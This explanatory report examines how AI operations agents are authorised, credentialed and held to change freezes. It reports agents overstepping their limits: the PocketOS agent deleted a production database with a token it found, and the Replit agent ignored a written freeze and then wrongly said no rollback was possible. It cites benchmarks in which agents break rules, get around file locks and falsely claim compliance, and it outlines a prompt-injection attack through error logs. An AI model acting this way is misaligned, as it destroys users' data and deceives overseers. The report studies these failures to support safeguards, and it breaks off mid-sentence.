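# Authority and accountability for AI agents that change production systems during incidents

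## How production changes are authorised and who may act during an incident

Organisations that run online services have rules about who may change their production systems (the live systems, as opposed to test copies), when, and with whose approval. Many companies now let AI agents investigate failures in these systems and sometimes repair them. Suppose a shop's checkout service fails at two in the morning during the busiest sales week of the year. Within minutes, an agent traces the failure to a settings change made the week before and is ready to restore the old settings. But management has forbidden all changes to the checkout service until the sales are over, and the on-call engineer has not yet answered her phone.

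What an agent may do during an incident depends mostly on rules that companies wrote for human engineers. These rules cover who must approve a change and who may touch the system at all while people are trying to repair it.

### Classes of change and who approves them

The usual vocabulary for approvals comes from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. Open Exam Prep's *Change Enablement*, a guide for certificate candidates, summarises ITIL 4 as defining a change as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could affect a service, even indirectly. Restarting a server also counts, even though the software stays the same, because it can cut off everyone using the server. In ITIL, the change authority is the person or group entitled to authorise a change, and who that is depends on the class of change.

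A standard change is a routine, low-risk change with a documented procedure. Atlassian's *ITSM for high-velocity teams* gives the example of replacing a failing router with an identical working one. When the organisation adopts the procedure, it assesses the risk and the change authority approves every later use, so an engineer replacing a router does not need to request approval again. Atlassian, which sells software for managing this kind of work, mentions companies that say they can automate as many as 70% of their standard changes.

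Someone must schedule and assess each normal change, such as Atlassian's example of switching data centres, and get it authorised. Descriptions of ITIL differ on who authorises these changes. Giva's *ITIL and Change Enablement* names the change advisory board, a committee of technical and business staff that reviews proposed changes. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's guide to ITIL 4, says the board only gives expert advice on high-impact changes, and that ITIL encourages organisations to delegate the decision to colleagues who review each other's work, or to automated tests. Atlassian likewise allows automated checks to approve low-risk normal changes. Under this second reading, software can already be a change authority, so a company that lets an AI agent's change through without a person's approval is extending an existing practice. The dispute is then over which changes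 should qualify.

An emergency change is one that cannot wait for the ordinary procedure. IT Process Maps' *Change Management* gives resolving a major incident as the typical case. An incident is an unplanned disruption of a service that people or agents are working to end. Putting back the checkout settings at two in the morning would be an emergency change. Such a change still needs approval, but the process is shorter and the decision moves to other people, commonly a small senior group whom the engineers can reach at any hour. This group decides with less testing and paperwork than it would otherwise want.

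The same action can fall into any of these classes. Restoring old settings is a standard change if the company has already approved a procedure for it, a normal change if an engineer proposes it when there is no incident, and an emergency change if the checkout is down. Someone must classify the repair before it can be approved, and because the class determines who approves it, an agent that classifies its own repair also chooses its approver.

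### What a change freeze is for

A change freeze is a period in which the organisation forbids changes to named systems unless someone grants an exception. New software versions and settings updates are a common cause of outages, so pausing them should reduce the number of outages. This slows development somewhat, but is worthwhile when an outage would be unusually damaging (a retailer's sales season, a bank's year-end) or when the people who could repair one are on holiday.

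The manager who runs the change process or the executive responsible for the service usually declares a freeze, though this varies between companies, and announces it on the change schedule, the shared calendar of planned changes. Open Exam Prep describes the schedule's purpose as reducing conflicts between changes and managing expectations about them. Giva's table leaves standard changes, which are approved in advance, off the schedule. Clearing the schedule therefore doesn't settle whether standard changes are still allowed, so the notice has to state whether the organisation has also suspended its advance approvals. An engineer who is unsure can ask a colleague what the notice meant. If an agent mainly performs restarts and similar routine repairs, a notice that omits this information leaves it unclear whether most of the agent's possible actions are allowed.

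There is also a limit to what the reasoning supports. A freeze rests on the judgement that leaving a system alone is safer than altering it. Once the system has failed, that judgement no longer holds for the failed part, although it may still hold for everything connected to it. This is why freezes normally allow exceptions, and why a flat prohibition is a poor guide at the moment when the checkout is down. (Whether any software actually refuses a change during a freeze, or the freeze exists only as a calendar entry, is a further matter.)

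### Who may act while an incident is under way

An approved change can still do harm if somebody makes it while others are working on the same system. The best-known treatment of this problem is *Managing Incidents*, a chapter in Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering (SRE), which is Google's name for running production systems with the methods of software engineering. The chapter adapts the emergency services' Incident Command System and uses an invented story to explain it.

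Mary is on call when one of her service's five data centres stops serving traffic. Two more follow, and the remaining ones overload. She suspects a recent update and rolls the servers back to the previous version, but it doesn't help. She phones Josephine, who wrote most of the code, at 3:30 a.m. Josephine's time. Two other colleagues log in and tell Mary that they are only looking. Vice-presidents keep asking when it will be over. Mary doesn't know that Josephine has also called Malcolm. He is sure that a simple change to CPU affinity (which processor cores a program runs on) will help the remaining servers, and he deploys it. Within seconds the servers restart with his change and crash.

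Google calls what Malcolm did "freelancing". He meant well and had the access he needed, but he did not coordinate with Mary, who was in charge of the troubleshooting. A change that worked would have caused trouble too, because Mary would have seen the servers recover without knowing why, and might have credited something she had just tried.

Google's remedy is to give people separate roles. The incident commander directs the response and assigns the work. An operations lead works on the system, someone else handles communication, and a planner handles longer-term matters, such as arranging handovers and recording how the system has departed from its normal state so that someone can restore it later. Google's rule on changes is that "the operations team should be the only group modifying the system during an incident." The commander keeps any role they have not delegated. According to the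 chapter, this separation gives people more autonomy because they no longer have to second-guess their colleagues.

In the chapter's second version of the story, Mary asks Sabrina to take command at the second alert. When Josephine and Robin join, Sabrina tells them to put Mary's tasks first and to keep Mary informed of anything else they do. This is looser than the rule might suggest, because people who have joined the operations team may act on their own initiative as long as they tell Mary. The strict prohibition applies to people outside the team.

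Google invented this case for teaching, so it shows what the rule is meant to prevent but does not show how often uncoordinated changes make outages worse. The rule is still current. Google announced a rewritten second edition of the book in October 2026 (Beyer and Huska, 2026, *SRE book second edition*), but the incident-management page of its *Site Reliability Engineering* site still directs readers to the 2016 chapter.

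The chapter does not say where an AI agent would fit. An agent that starts work because an alert fired, reaches its own diagnosis and applies its own repair is in Malcolm's position, but acts faster. If it instead takes tasks from the operations lead and reports each step, it is in Robin's. A company has to decide beforehand which role its agent will have. In the checkout example, the incident has already begun, because Google's guidelines count any outage that customers can see as an incident, but nobody has yet taken command. The agent therefore has no operations team to belong to and no one to inform.

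### Operations agents and Google's system

An operations agent is an AI agent that investigates failures in production systems and can propose or make changes to them. Microsoft sells one that, according to its *Azure SRE Agent documentation*, finds root causes, proposes remedies and automates responses within limits and approval steps that the customer sets.

Companies automated repairs with fixed scripts long before AI agents existed. A script is tied to a particular alert and runs the same steps each time that alert fires. TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* contrasts this with an agent, which selects an action to suit the current state of the system. The article draws on the views of people who sell such products. One of them, Komodor's technology chief, estimates that the company's agent resolves about 30% of cases alone and merely notifies a human, a figure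 that deserves some caution given its source. The contrast between scripts and agents is sound, however, and it directly affects approval. A change authority can read a script and know what it will do. With an agent, the authority can approve a list of permitted actions, but not the choice among them, which the agent makes afresh each time. For example, restarting a server may be a standard change, but nobody has reviewed the agent's decision to restart a particular server at a particular moment.

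*AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, gives one of the more detailed accounts of such a system. Google's agent, AI Operator, is the first to respond to an alert. It runs several investigations in parallel, settles on a probable cause, selects a repair and sends a request to a separate control service, Actus. Actus turns the request into a concrete plan, checks the plan and then executes it. The checks include a trial run that changes nothing, a test of whether the action concerns an open incident, and a search for other actions in progress. A human engineer must approve repairs for critical operations before they are carried out, but in minor incidents the system proceeds without approval. AI Operator then waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it does not. If it cannot find the cause, it passes the case and its notes to a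 human. The paper also calls Actus an "Actuation Agent", which is a little misleading because Actus is designed to apply fixed, predictable checks before the AI model's repairs reach the production system. Google reports that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but gives no figure for how often its repairs were wrong.

The white paper is undated. A companion blog post by two of its four authors, *AI in SRE* (Malesevic and Heiser, 2026), appeared on May 28, 2026. *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint*, a commentary by Devineni, an independent engineer, gives the same date for the paper. The companion post uses a different title for the paper, *AI in SRE Practice: Moving Beyond Automation at Google*, but this is most likely the same document.

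Malesevic and Heiser see no need for agents to replace scripts and other conventional automation that already works. They acknowledge that the newer AI-based systems are "not always deterministic", meaning that the same situation may not produce the same action twice. They describe the agents as a layer on top of Google's existing incident process, with its roles and responsibilities still in place.

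Some vendors want AI agents to command incidents. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, December 2026) reported that NeuBird AI had launched a product that makes its agent the incident commander and brings in humans when it needs their judgement. This would solve the problem of incidents that have no commander, but it would also let the agent decide who else may act. NeuBird's president said in the broadcast interview covered by the article that the product can help build and roll out a security patch, with the customer's approvals and gates, in "milliseconds to seconds". This is a vendor's claim about its own new product. If the figure is right, a person can hardly be giving those approvals, since nobody can read and approve a patch in that time.

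### Ability, permission and accountability

The ability to make a change, permission to make it and accountability for it can each exist without the others.

Whoever has working credentials and a tool that reaches the system is technically able to change it, as Malcolm was. Permission comes from a change authority or, during an incident, from the people running the response, and a freeze withdraws it. Google's January 2026 walkthrough of incident response, which @IT's *猶予は5分 Googleは生成AIで障害対応をどう効率化しているか* (2026) summarised for Japanese readers, shows the difference. Even when the AI tool selects a valid command, a policy layer checks whether present circumstances allow it. Google's examples are a ban on restarting a service everywhere at once during peak traffic and a requirement that two people approve. The restart command would still work technically under either rule. Without such a layer,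 a forbidden change remains possible, and the rule depends on whoever holds the credentials choosing to follow it. An engineer can also have permission without ability, for example when an emergency change is approved but the engineer can't log in because the outage has taken down the login service too.

Accountability concerns who must explain the change afterwards, put right the damage and accept the consequences. Good records help to determine this but are not enough. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every agent to have an identity distinct from any human's, and every action to be permanently recorded under that identity. Malesevic and Heiser add that an agent must be able to explain why it acted and which options it rejected. From such a record, an investigator can learn which agent restored the checkout settings, when and on what grounds, but not who owes the shop's customers an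 explanation.

When a human engineer breaks a freeze, the person who had the access also knew the rule, and the company can question them the next day. When an agent breaks one, the access, the knowledge of the rule and the responsibility to answer for the change no longer belong to one person. Suppose an agent restores the old settings in the middle of the sales week, and those settings corrupt the orders that customers have placed since the update. The company might turn to the engineer who was asleep, the manager who declared the freeze but named nobody to grant exceptions at night, or the team that gave the agent its credentials, although none of them decided to make that change at that moment.

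## Whose permissions the agent uses

The team that gives the agent its credentials chooses them long before an incident. A credential is the data that proves to a system who is making a request. That choice determines what the agent can change, whose name appears in the records, and what the company can switch off if a repair goes wrong.

### What happens when an agent requests a change

In the checkout example, the agent restores the old settings by sending a message to the cloud provider's API, the interface through which programs give the provider instructions. The message specifies an operation (replace these settings) and a target (the checkout service), and includes a token, a string of characters that serves as the credential.

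The provider's software checks that the token is genuine and has not expired or been revoked. It then compares the operation and the target with the token's permissions. If the permissions cover the request, the software makes the change and logs the time, the operation, the target and the token's account.

These checks do not establish whether the change is a good idea or who sent the request, because most such tokens are bearer tokens, which the provider accepts from anyone who holds them. If the agent uses the on-call engineer's token to restore the settings at two in the morning while she is asleep, the log will record the change as hers. A provider can reliably tell an agent's requests from a person's only if the agent has its own credential. The agent's software could also label its requests, but the provider could not verify the label.

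How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on the kind of token. Some providers look up every token in a central record, so a revoked one stops working at once. Other tokens contain their own permissions and expiry time, digitally signed by the issuer. A service can check such a token without contacting the issuer, which is faster and still works if the issuer is down. But a service that relies on this check alone will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Revoking either kind of token does not undo requests the provider has already carried out.

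### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest arrangement is to let the agent use its operator's credential, which gives it access to everything she can reach. An on-call engineer usually has broad permissions because nobody knows in advance what will fail, so an agent that only needs to change the checkout settings might also be able to delete the customer database. In one outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the company's Kiro coding tool had its operator's permissions. Sharing a credential also makes the agent hard to stop, because revoking it during an incident locks out the engineer just when the company needs her.

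Fisher (2026) argues against this practice in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to @IT's Japanese summary of the post, *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, one reason is that the company will struggle to establish afterwards who carried out an operation, which can become a legal problem with financial transactions or medical information. Engineers can adopt the practice without really deciding to, because an agent that runs on an engineer's own computer often works with the permissions of her account. The company then finds it hard to track the agent in its central register of identities.

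A company can instead give the agent a standing credential of its own. The agent's actions then appear in the log under its own name, and staff can revoke its access without affecting any human's. But the credential has to cover every repair the agent might make, and it stays valid between incidents, when the agent has nothing to repair. Someone also has to store it. According to @IT, NIST is concerned that long-lived keys end up in readable form in configuration files and logs, where other people or programs can pick them up.

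Under the remaining arrangement, the agent has a lasting identity but receives permissions only for specific tasks. To make a repair, it identifies itself to an issuing service, which returns a token for that task, such as one that permits changes to the checkout settings for fifteen minutes. A stolen token works only until it expires, which is soon. If the repair goes badly, staff can revoke that token alone or stop the service from issuing the agent any more.

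This makes the issuing service a valuable target. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack that NIST cites, in which foreign intruders stole a signing key and forged tokens for government email accounts with it. They took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Short expiry times don't stop an attacker like this, who can replace each expired token with a new one.

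### The PocketOS deletion

In all three arrangements, the company means to give the agent its access. An agent may also find a credential that somebody left within its reach. This happened at PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car-rental businesses for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the case to 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted the next day.

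PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor whose built-in AI agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the company's systems, when it came across credentials that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one, in a file unrelated to the task, that Crane had created to add and remove web domains. The agent used the token to send Railway's API a single instruction, "volumeDelete". The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. As far as Crane could tell, it also destroyed the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

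This was a coding agent and no incident was under way, but, like an operations agent, it encountered a fault, chose a fix and applied it.

The most recent backup that Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

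Those 30 hours run only until Crane wrote his post, though they are often taken as the length of the disruption. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, says that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces an announcement dated Monday 27 April and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for about two days. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of his contacting Crane. Crane agrees about the half hour, but says he had publicly notified Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion.

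Railway's written reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms the central facts. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, and the API ran the agent's command exactly as it would have run one from an engineer or a deployment script. Until that week, the API deleted volumes immediately, while anyone who deleted one through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

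Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, so every one gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, which users can narrow further to a single environment such as staging. Crane's token was the broadest type, though Railway concedes that its website did not make the choice obvious. But these types limit where a token works, not what it can do there, so even the narrowest token for managing production domains could apparently have deleted the production volume. Only Railway's separate scheme for outside applications, in which a user grants specific permissions, seems to come close to what Crane wanted.

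Crane first said the backups had been deleted, relying on Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that the backups only appeared to be gone and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. The successful recovery supports Railway's account, but during an outage, a customer who can't see a backup or find out whether it exists is not much better off than one with no backup.

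Cooper also told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions. This doesn't quite match his company's account, in which the agent found the token. PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it, but neither side says that anyone gave it to the agent for this task.

Crane's complaints about Cursor are harder to assess. He wrote that the company advertised protections against destructive commands and that these failed. Leib reported that ABC News had asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either. Neither report includes Cursor's explanation of whether its protections were active or were meant to cover such a command.

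Crane relies heavily on the explanation the agent gave when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the action. But the reply also quotes one of the agent's instructions, which prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user requested them. Read literally, that rule did not cover deleting a storage volume through an API.

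PocketOS needed to keep the broader token out of reach of Cursor's agent. Giving the agent a short-lived token for staging would not have prevented the deletion on its own, since the broader token would still have been in the file. Nobody could have noticed the mistake and revoked that token within nine seconds. For agents that run on an engineer's computer, NIST suggests using a sandbox, which lets them reach only selected files and services, according to @IT.

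Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. It also promotes a connection for AI tools that leaves no token on disk. The user logs in through a browser and selects the projects the tool may reach, and Railway issues short-lived tokens for a fixed set of operations. The agent in April bypassed Railway's safer routes by calling the API directly. Another agent could do the same if it found an old token, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent using this connection cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

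### Google's separation of agents from people

Google's rules bar its operations agents from using their developers' standing credentials. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that a single mistaken prompt could otherwise bring down Google's services worldwide. Each agent must prove its own identity and receives access only on demand, with the permissions it needs.

The separate identity makes the records clearer and also lets software block requests that agents aren't allowed to make. Google reserves some actions for humans, and its software can refuse an agent that attempts one only if the credential shows that the request came from an agent.

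Google's engineers also have emergency controls, called the "Red Button", that let them pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without human approval across all of Google's systems. Agents that lose this permission can still investigate and propose repairs for people to approve. Using these controls doesn't require Google to disable an engineer's account during an outage.

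As a safeguard beyond credentials, the white paper requires that no infrastructure tool be able to take down production by itself, whoever calls it. Railway's API did not meet this standard in April, because one request with a valid token was enough to delete a company's database. The 48-hour delay corrects that fault in the tool and protects customers from careless engineers as well as agents. Google says it enforces its rules strictly, but the paper includes no audit of how fully its agents comply.

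### The state of the standards

Companies that want a similar arrangement without building it all themselves need common standards, and these are incomplete. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) opened a consultation with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper covers basic questions, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only as long as a task, and how an organisation should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

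In October, after receiving more than 600 responses, NIST published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. The principles also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to attempt.

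This separation matters because operations agents read text that outsiders can influence. An attacker might type an instruction into a shop's address field, knowing that the failed order will appear in an error log. If the agent reads the log and follows the instruction, the attacker has used the agent's permissions to make a change they could not make themselves. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack. According to NIST, no single principle stops it, so an organisation has to combine limited permissions and clear delegation with fixed access rules enforced outside the AI model.

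Several existing standards supply parts of such a system, and @IT lists the ones in NIST's August post. SPIFFE gives a running program an identity it can prove to other programs. OAuth 2.0 lets a service issue limited tokens to software that acts for a user, and an extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the software specify the action in detail, such as replacing the checkout settings. DPoP ties a token to a secret key, so a copy of the token is useless without the key, although an agent on the same computer might find both. Transaction Tokens pass on the details of the original authorisation when one service calls another. AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation (an industry body for identity standards), gives programs a common way to ask a separate policy service whether to allow a request.

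These standards work only if someone chooses sensible limits. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidance on protecting tokens. According to Help Net Security, it makes cloud providers responsible for issuing tokens securely and offering suitable controls, and customers responsible for configuring those controls and reviewing the permissions they have granted. The guidance is for US federal agencies and their suppliers, but this division fits the PocketOS case well. Railway offered narrower tokens without making the choice clear, and PocketOS kept a powerful token without knowing what it could do.

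NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet satisfy all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and a practical guide, and the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order of September 2026.)

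### Whether task-by-task credentials slow recovery

During an outage, the delay from requesting a credential for every repair depends on who issues it. If software issues the credential under rules the company has already set, the request adds one exchange of messages between computers. If a person must approve each credential, the agent has to wait for that person, but it would wait just as long for approval of the repair itself.

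Google gives no figure for the delay that on-demand access adds, but its other measurements suggest that diagnosis takes up much of the recovery time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that showing engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Dashboards that gather evidence automatically reduced it by about 44% in the incidents they supported. Both tools help mainly with diagnosis, which requires permission to read data but not to change anything. A company can therefore let the agent investigate immediately and issue a credential for the repair after the agent has chosen what to do. Google's agent for gathering information about alerts has read-only access and usually about two minutes to work. An automated credential request is unlikely to add much to a process that takes minutes, though this is an inference from one company's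 figures about its own tools.

Refusals may delay a repair more than the requests do. Suppose the agent has a token for the checkout settings, but restoring them does not help and it needs to restart the servers. It must then apply again, and the issuing service may refuse because nobody foresaw this repair. Authorising a set of actions for the whole incident could avoid this problem. @IT reports that NIST points to work on "flight plans", which people approve beforehand and which limit what an agent may do. A flight plan for the checkout service might permit restoring the settings, restarting the servers and returning to the previous software version, all within one hour. The more actions and time such a plan allows, the more it resembles a standing credential.

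Short-lived credentials also make recovery depend on the service that issues them. If the outage takes down that service, neither the agent nor an engineer who relies on the same service can get a new token, unless the company has kept emergency access that works without it.

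## Whether a change freeze can bind an agent

Credentials limit what an agent can change at all times. A change freeze adds a limit for a fixed period, and a company can impose one in two ways. It can put the freeze in the text the agent reads, for example "make no changes to the checkout service until Tuesday". Or it can set up an enforcement point, which is software outside the agent that refuses forbidden changes.

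A written freeze usually has some influence on an agent, but it cannot block a change the agent attempts anyway. The language model produces its next action from the freeze instruction together with the task, the error messages and the rest of the conversation. An enforcement point refuses the request itself, so it blocks the change whether the agent misread the freeze, never received it or gave the outage priority. But it can only refuse requests that reach it, and most production systems can be accessed in several ways.

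### The Replit case

The best-known failure of a written freeze happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service where people build and run software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, the business-software community he founded. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Nine days into the project, the agent deleted the live database, which by SaaStr's account held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

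Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune that the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time. The freeze consisted of instructions Lemkin had typed to the agent. SaaStr says the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. It also says nobody could have enforced a true freeze on Replit as it then worked. The app used one database for both development and live use, which SaaStr had not realised, so an agent doing development work could delete live data without further permission.

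When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback (returning the app to an earlier saved state) would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself, and The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr says the agent "lied", but also that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which would be enough to explain the wrong answer. According to SaaStr, that answer nearly prevented the recovery.

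Much of the coverage repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. Like the agent's reply to Crane in the PocketOS case, this statement is generated text and not evidence of what caused the deletion. Nobody can check it, and the agent's statement about rollback, which Lemkin could check, was false.

The public record is also incomplete. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and it considers "production" a grand word for a hastily built test project. Without the transcript, outsiders cannot tell how he worded the freeze, when he last repeated it before the deletion, or whether he later made a request that conflicted with it. Some summaries get the outcome wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an incident entry labeled "AI generated", reports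 permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described this feature as in beta. Replit also improved its rollback system and promised a planning mode, in which the user can discuss the project with the agent without risk to the code. Masad offered this mode in answer to complaints about ignored freezes, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze. A planning mode restrains the agent only while the user stays in it, and it does not block changes from other sources.

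Replit's current documentation describes a firmer limit. The agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. Changes it makes to the structure of the development database reach production only when the user publishes the app and approves them. These restrictions would have prevented the July 2025 deletion even without a freeze.

This protection restricts who can make a change, not when, so it isn't a freeze. The user can still publish a new version in the middle of a sales week. The documentation also tells users to check whether their app connects to a database that Replit doesn't manage, which this protection may not cover. Separation also took time to reach older projects, and some copied apps shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

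### How often agents break written restrictions

The Replit case shows that an agent can break a written freeze, but not how often agents do so. *Unfinished-Bench* measures this for something close to a freeze. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 openly available models office tasks in seven invented organisations. Each of the 97 scenarios contains a task that the agent cannot finish without breaking a rule. The agent can either do part of the work and report back, or break the rule and finish. The people who could approve an exception are away, and the agent cannot ask them.

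The researchers varied where the rule appeared. In one version it was in an internal document that the task mentioned, and in another the user stated it in the request. They also ran each task with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, the agent received instructions to finish the task, and if it stopped early, it received an automatic message to continue, up to six times.

Without pressure, the models broke 32.2% of the rules in documents and 4.7% of the rules the user stated. Pressure raised these rates to 43.6% and 8.5%. In the 14 scenarios most like a freeze, a tool offers an emergency option that skips an approval, a change window (a period when changes are allowed) or a review. In those scenarios, pressure raised the rate from 28.6% to 50.9% for rules in documents and from 0.0% to 1.8% for rules the user stated.

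These averages combine very different results across models. In the 14 freeze-like scenarios, with the rule in a document and pressure to finish, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer 30B broke the rule in all 28 of their runs, while GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never broke it. GLM 5.3 carried out the same kind of action in 94.3% of control runs where no rule forbade it, so the two compliant models weren't just reluctant to act in general.

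In most violations, the agent had already found the rule. When agents under pressure broke a rule in a document, the rule's text had appeared in their tool output before they first used a work tool in 98.3% of cases. In a sample of transcripts classified by another AI model, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it in 87 of 98 such violations. Across the sampled violations of both kinds of rule, agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason (83%). In 23% they cited the fact that the tool allowed the action, and in 20% they assumed that the tool would block anything wrong. These stated reasons may not be the real causes, but they suggest that documenting a freeze while leaving the tools open is particularly risky, because an agent may treat a working command as permission.

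The agents' own reports are a poor way to find out whether they obeyed a freeze. After 12 of its 20 sampled violations, Gemma 4 26B reported that it had complied.

Written rules can still have a large effect. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested three models on coding tasks that required editing a read-only file. With no written rule, the models tried to get around the lock in 87% to 94% of runs. When the project's instructions prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13% of runs.

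An instruction has this effect only if the agent receives it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and counted the actions that went beyond them. When they removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The full study covered about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six underlying models, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). An agent can't follow a freeze that a manager announces by email unless someone adds it to the agent's instructions.

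Agents may also violate written constraints to meet performance targets. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 scenarios, each in two versions. The agent's instructions included ethical, legal or safety constraints, and the task included a target that was easier to reach by violating them. A panel of AI models judged the results. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no intentional violations in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 committed them in 21.2% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 43.8% and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. With only 40 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7's true rate could still be several percent. *ScopeBench* (2026) found a similar spread, an estimated 13.3% to 65.6% of runs, when it gave security-testing agents written limits on what they could attack. Those agents' job is to break into systems, so their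 rates are weaker evidence of how an agent that repairs servers would behave.

Records of ordinary use show the same problem but don't give a comparable rate. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of these episodes, which is a share of the complaints, not of the sessions. Some of the constraints were minor, such as a request to reuse an existing to-do list. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists a more serious case, in which an agent told "Do NOT modify any existing code" changed core configuration files, after which the system failed to start.

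### How far these results apply to operations

The percentages from these experiments do not predict how often an operations agent will break a freeze. Lee and colleagues built every scenario so that the task and the rule conflicted, whereas a freeze matters only when the agent has a change to make. They also tested no proprietary models. Li and colleagues say that their benchmark cannot estimate how often incidents will happen in deployment.

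Agents may also behave worse during an outage, because incidents can last for hours and the agent's tools may be failing too. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that longer tasks and unreliable tools each made agents less likely to satisfy explicit requirements, although the tasks in that part of the study involved planning trips.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real operations work, such as restarting deployments, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent affected the wrong target or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The instructions were often vague and did not forbid anything, so these figures do not measure disobedience. But saying that the task was on a shared or production system barely reduced the agents' willingness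 to act. A company therefore shouldn't assume that an agent will be more careful just because the system is live.

In *Unfinished-Bench*, the documents allow the emergency option only under certain conditions, such as an open incident, and the scenarios never meet them. An operations agent often works during a real incident, when that condition may hold. It then has to judge whether this outage justifies this change, which is harder than noticing that no incident exists.

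Even a low rate matters if the agent faces the decision often. Suppose an agent breaks a freeze in 1.8% of conflicts, the average for user-stated rules in the freeze-like scenarios under pressure, and meets fifty conflicts during a sales season. If the conflicts were independent, it would have about a 60% chance of breaking the freeze at least once. Real conflicts are not independent, and the better models would break the freeze much less often. But a retailer that can't accept even one forbidden change needs something more reliable than the instruction.

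### How software enforces a freeze

A change calendar records when changes are allowed, but it doesn't block changes on its own. For example, programs can query AWS's Change Calendar to find out whether changes are currently allowed. AWS's own automation tools can check it before they run, but an ordinary request to change something on AWS goes ahead without this check.

Many companies install changes through a deployment pipeline, an automated sequence that tests a change and then applies it to production. A gate in the pipeline can stop the sequence during a freeze. In GitLab, a platform for storing and releasing code, a team enters the freeze dates, and GitLab sets a variable in pipelines during that period. The team must also add a rule to its deployment job that skips the job when the variable is present. Without this rule, the freeze appears in the settings but the deployment still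 runs.

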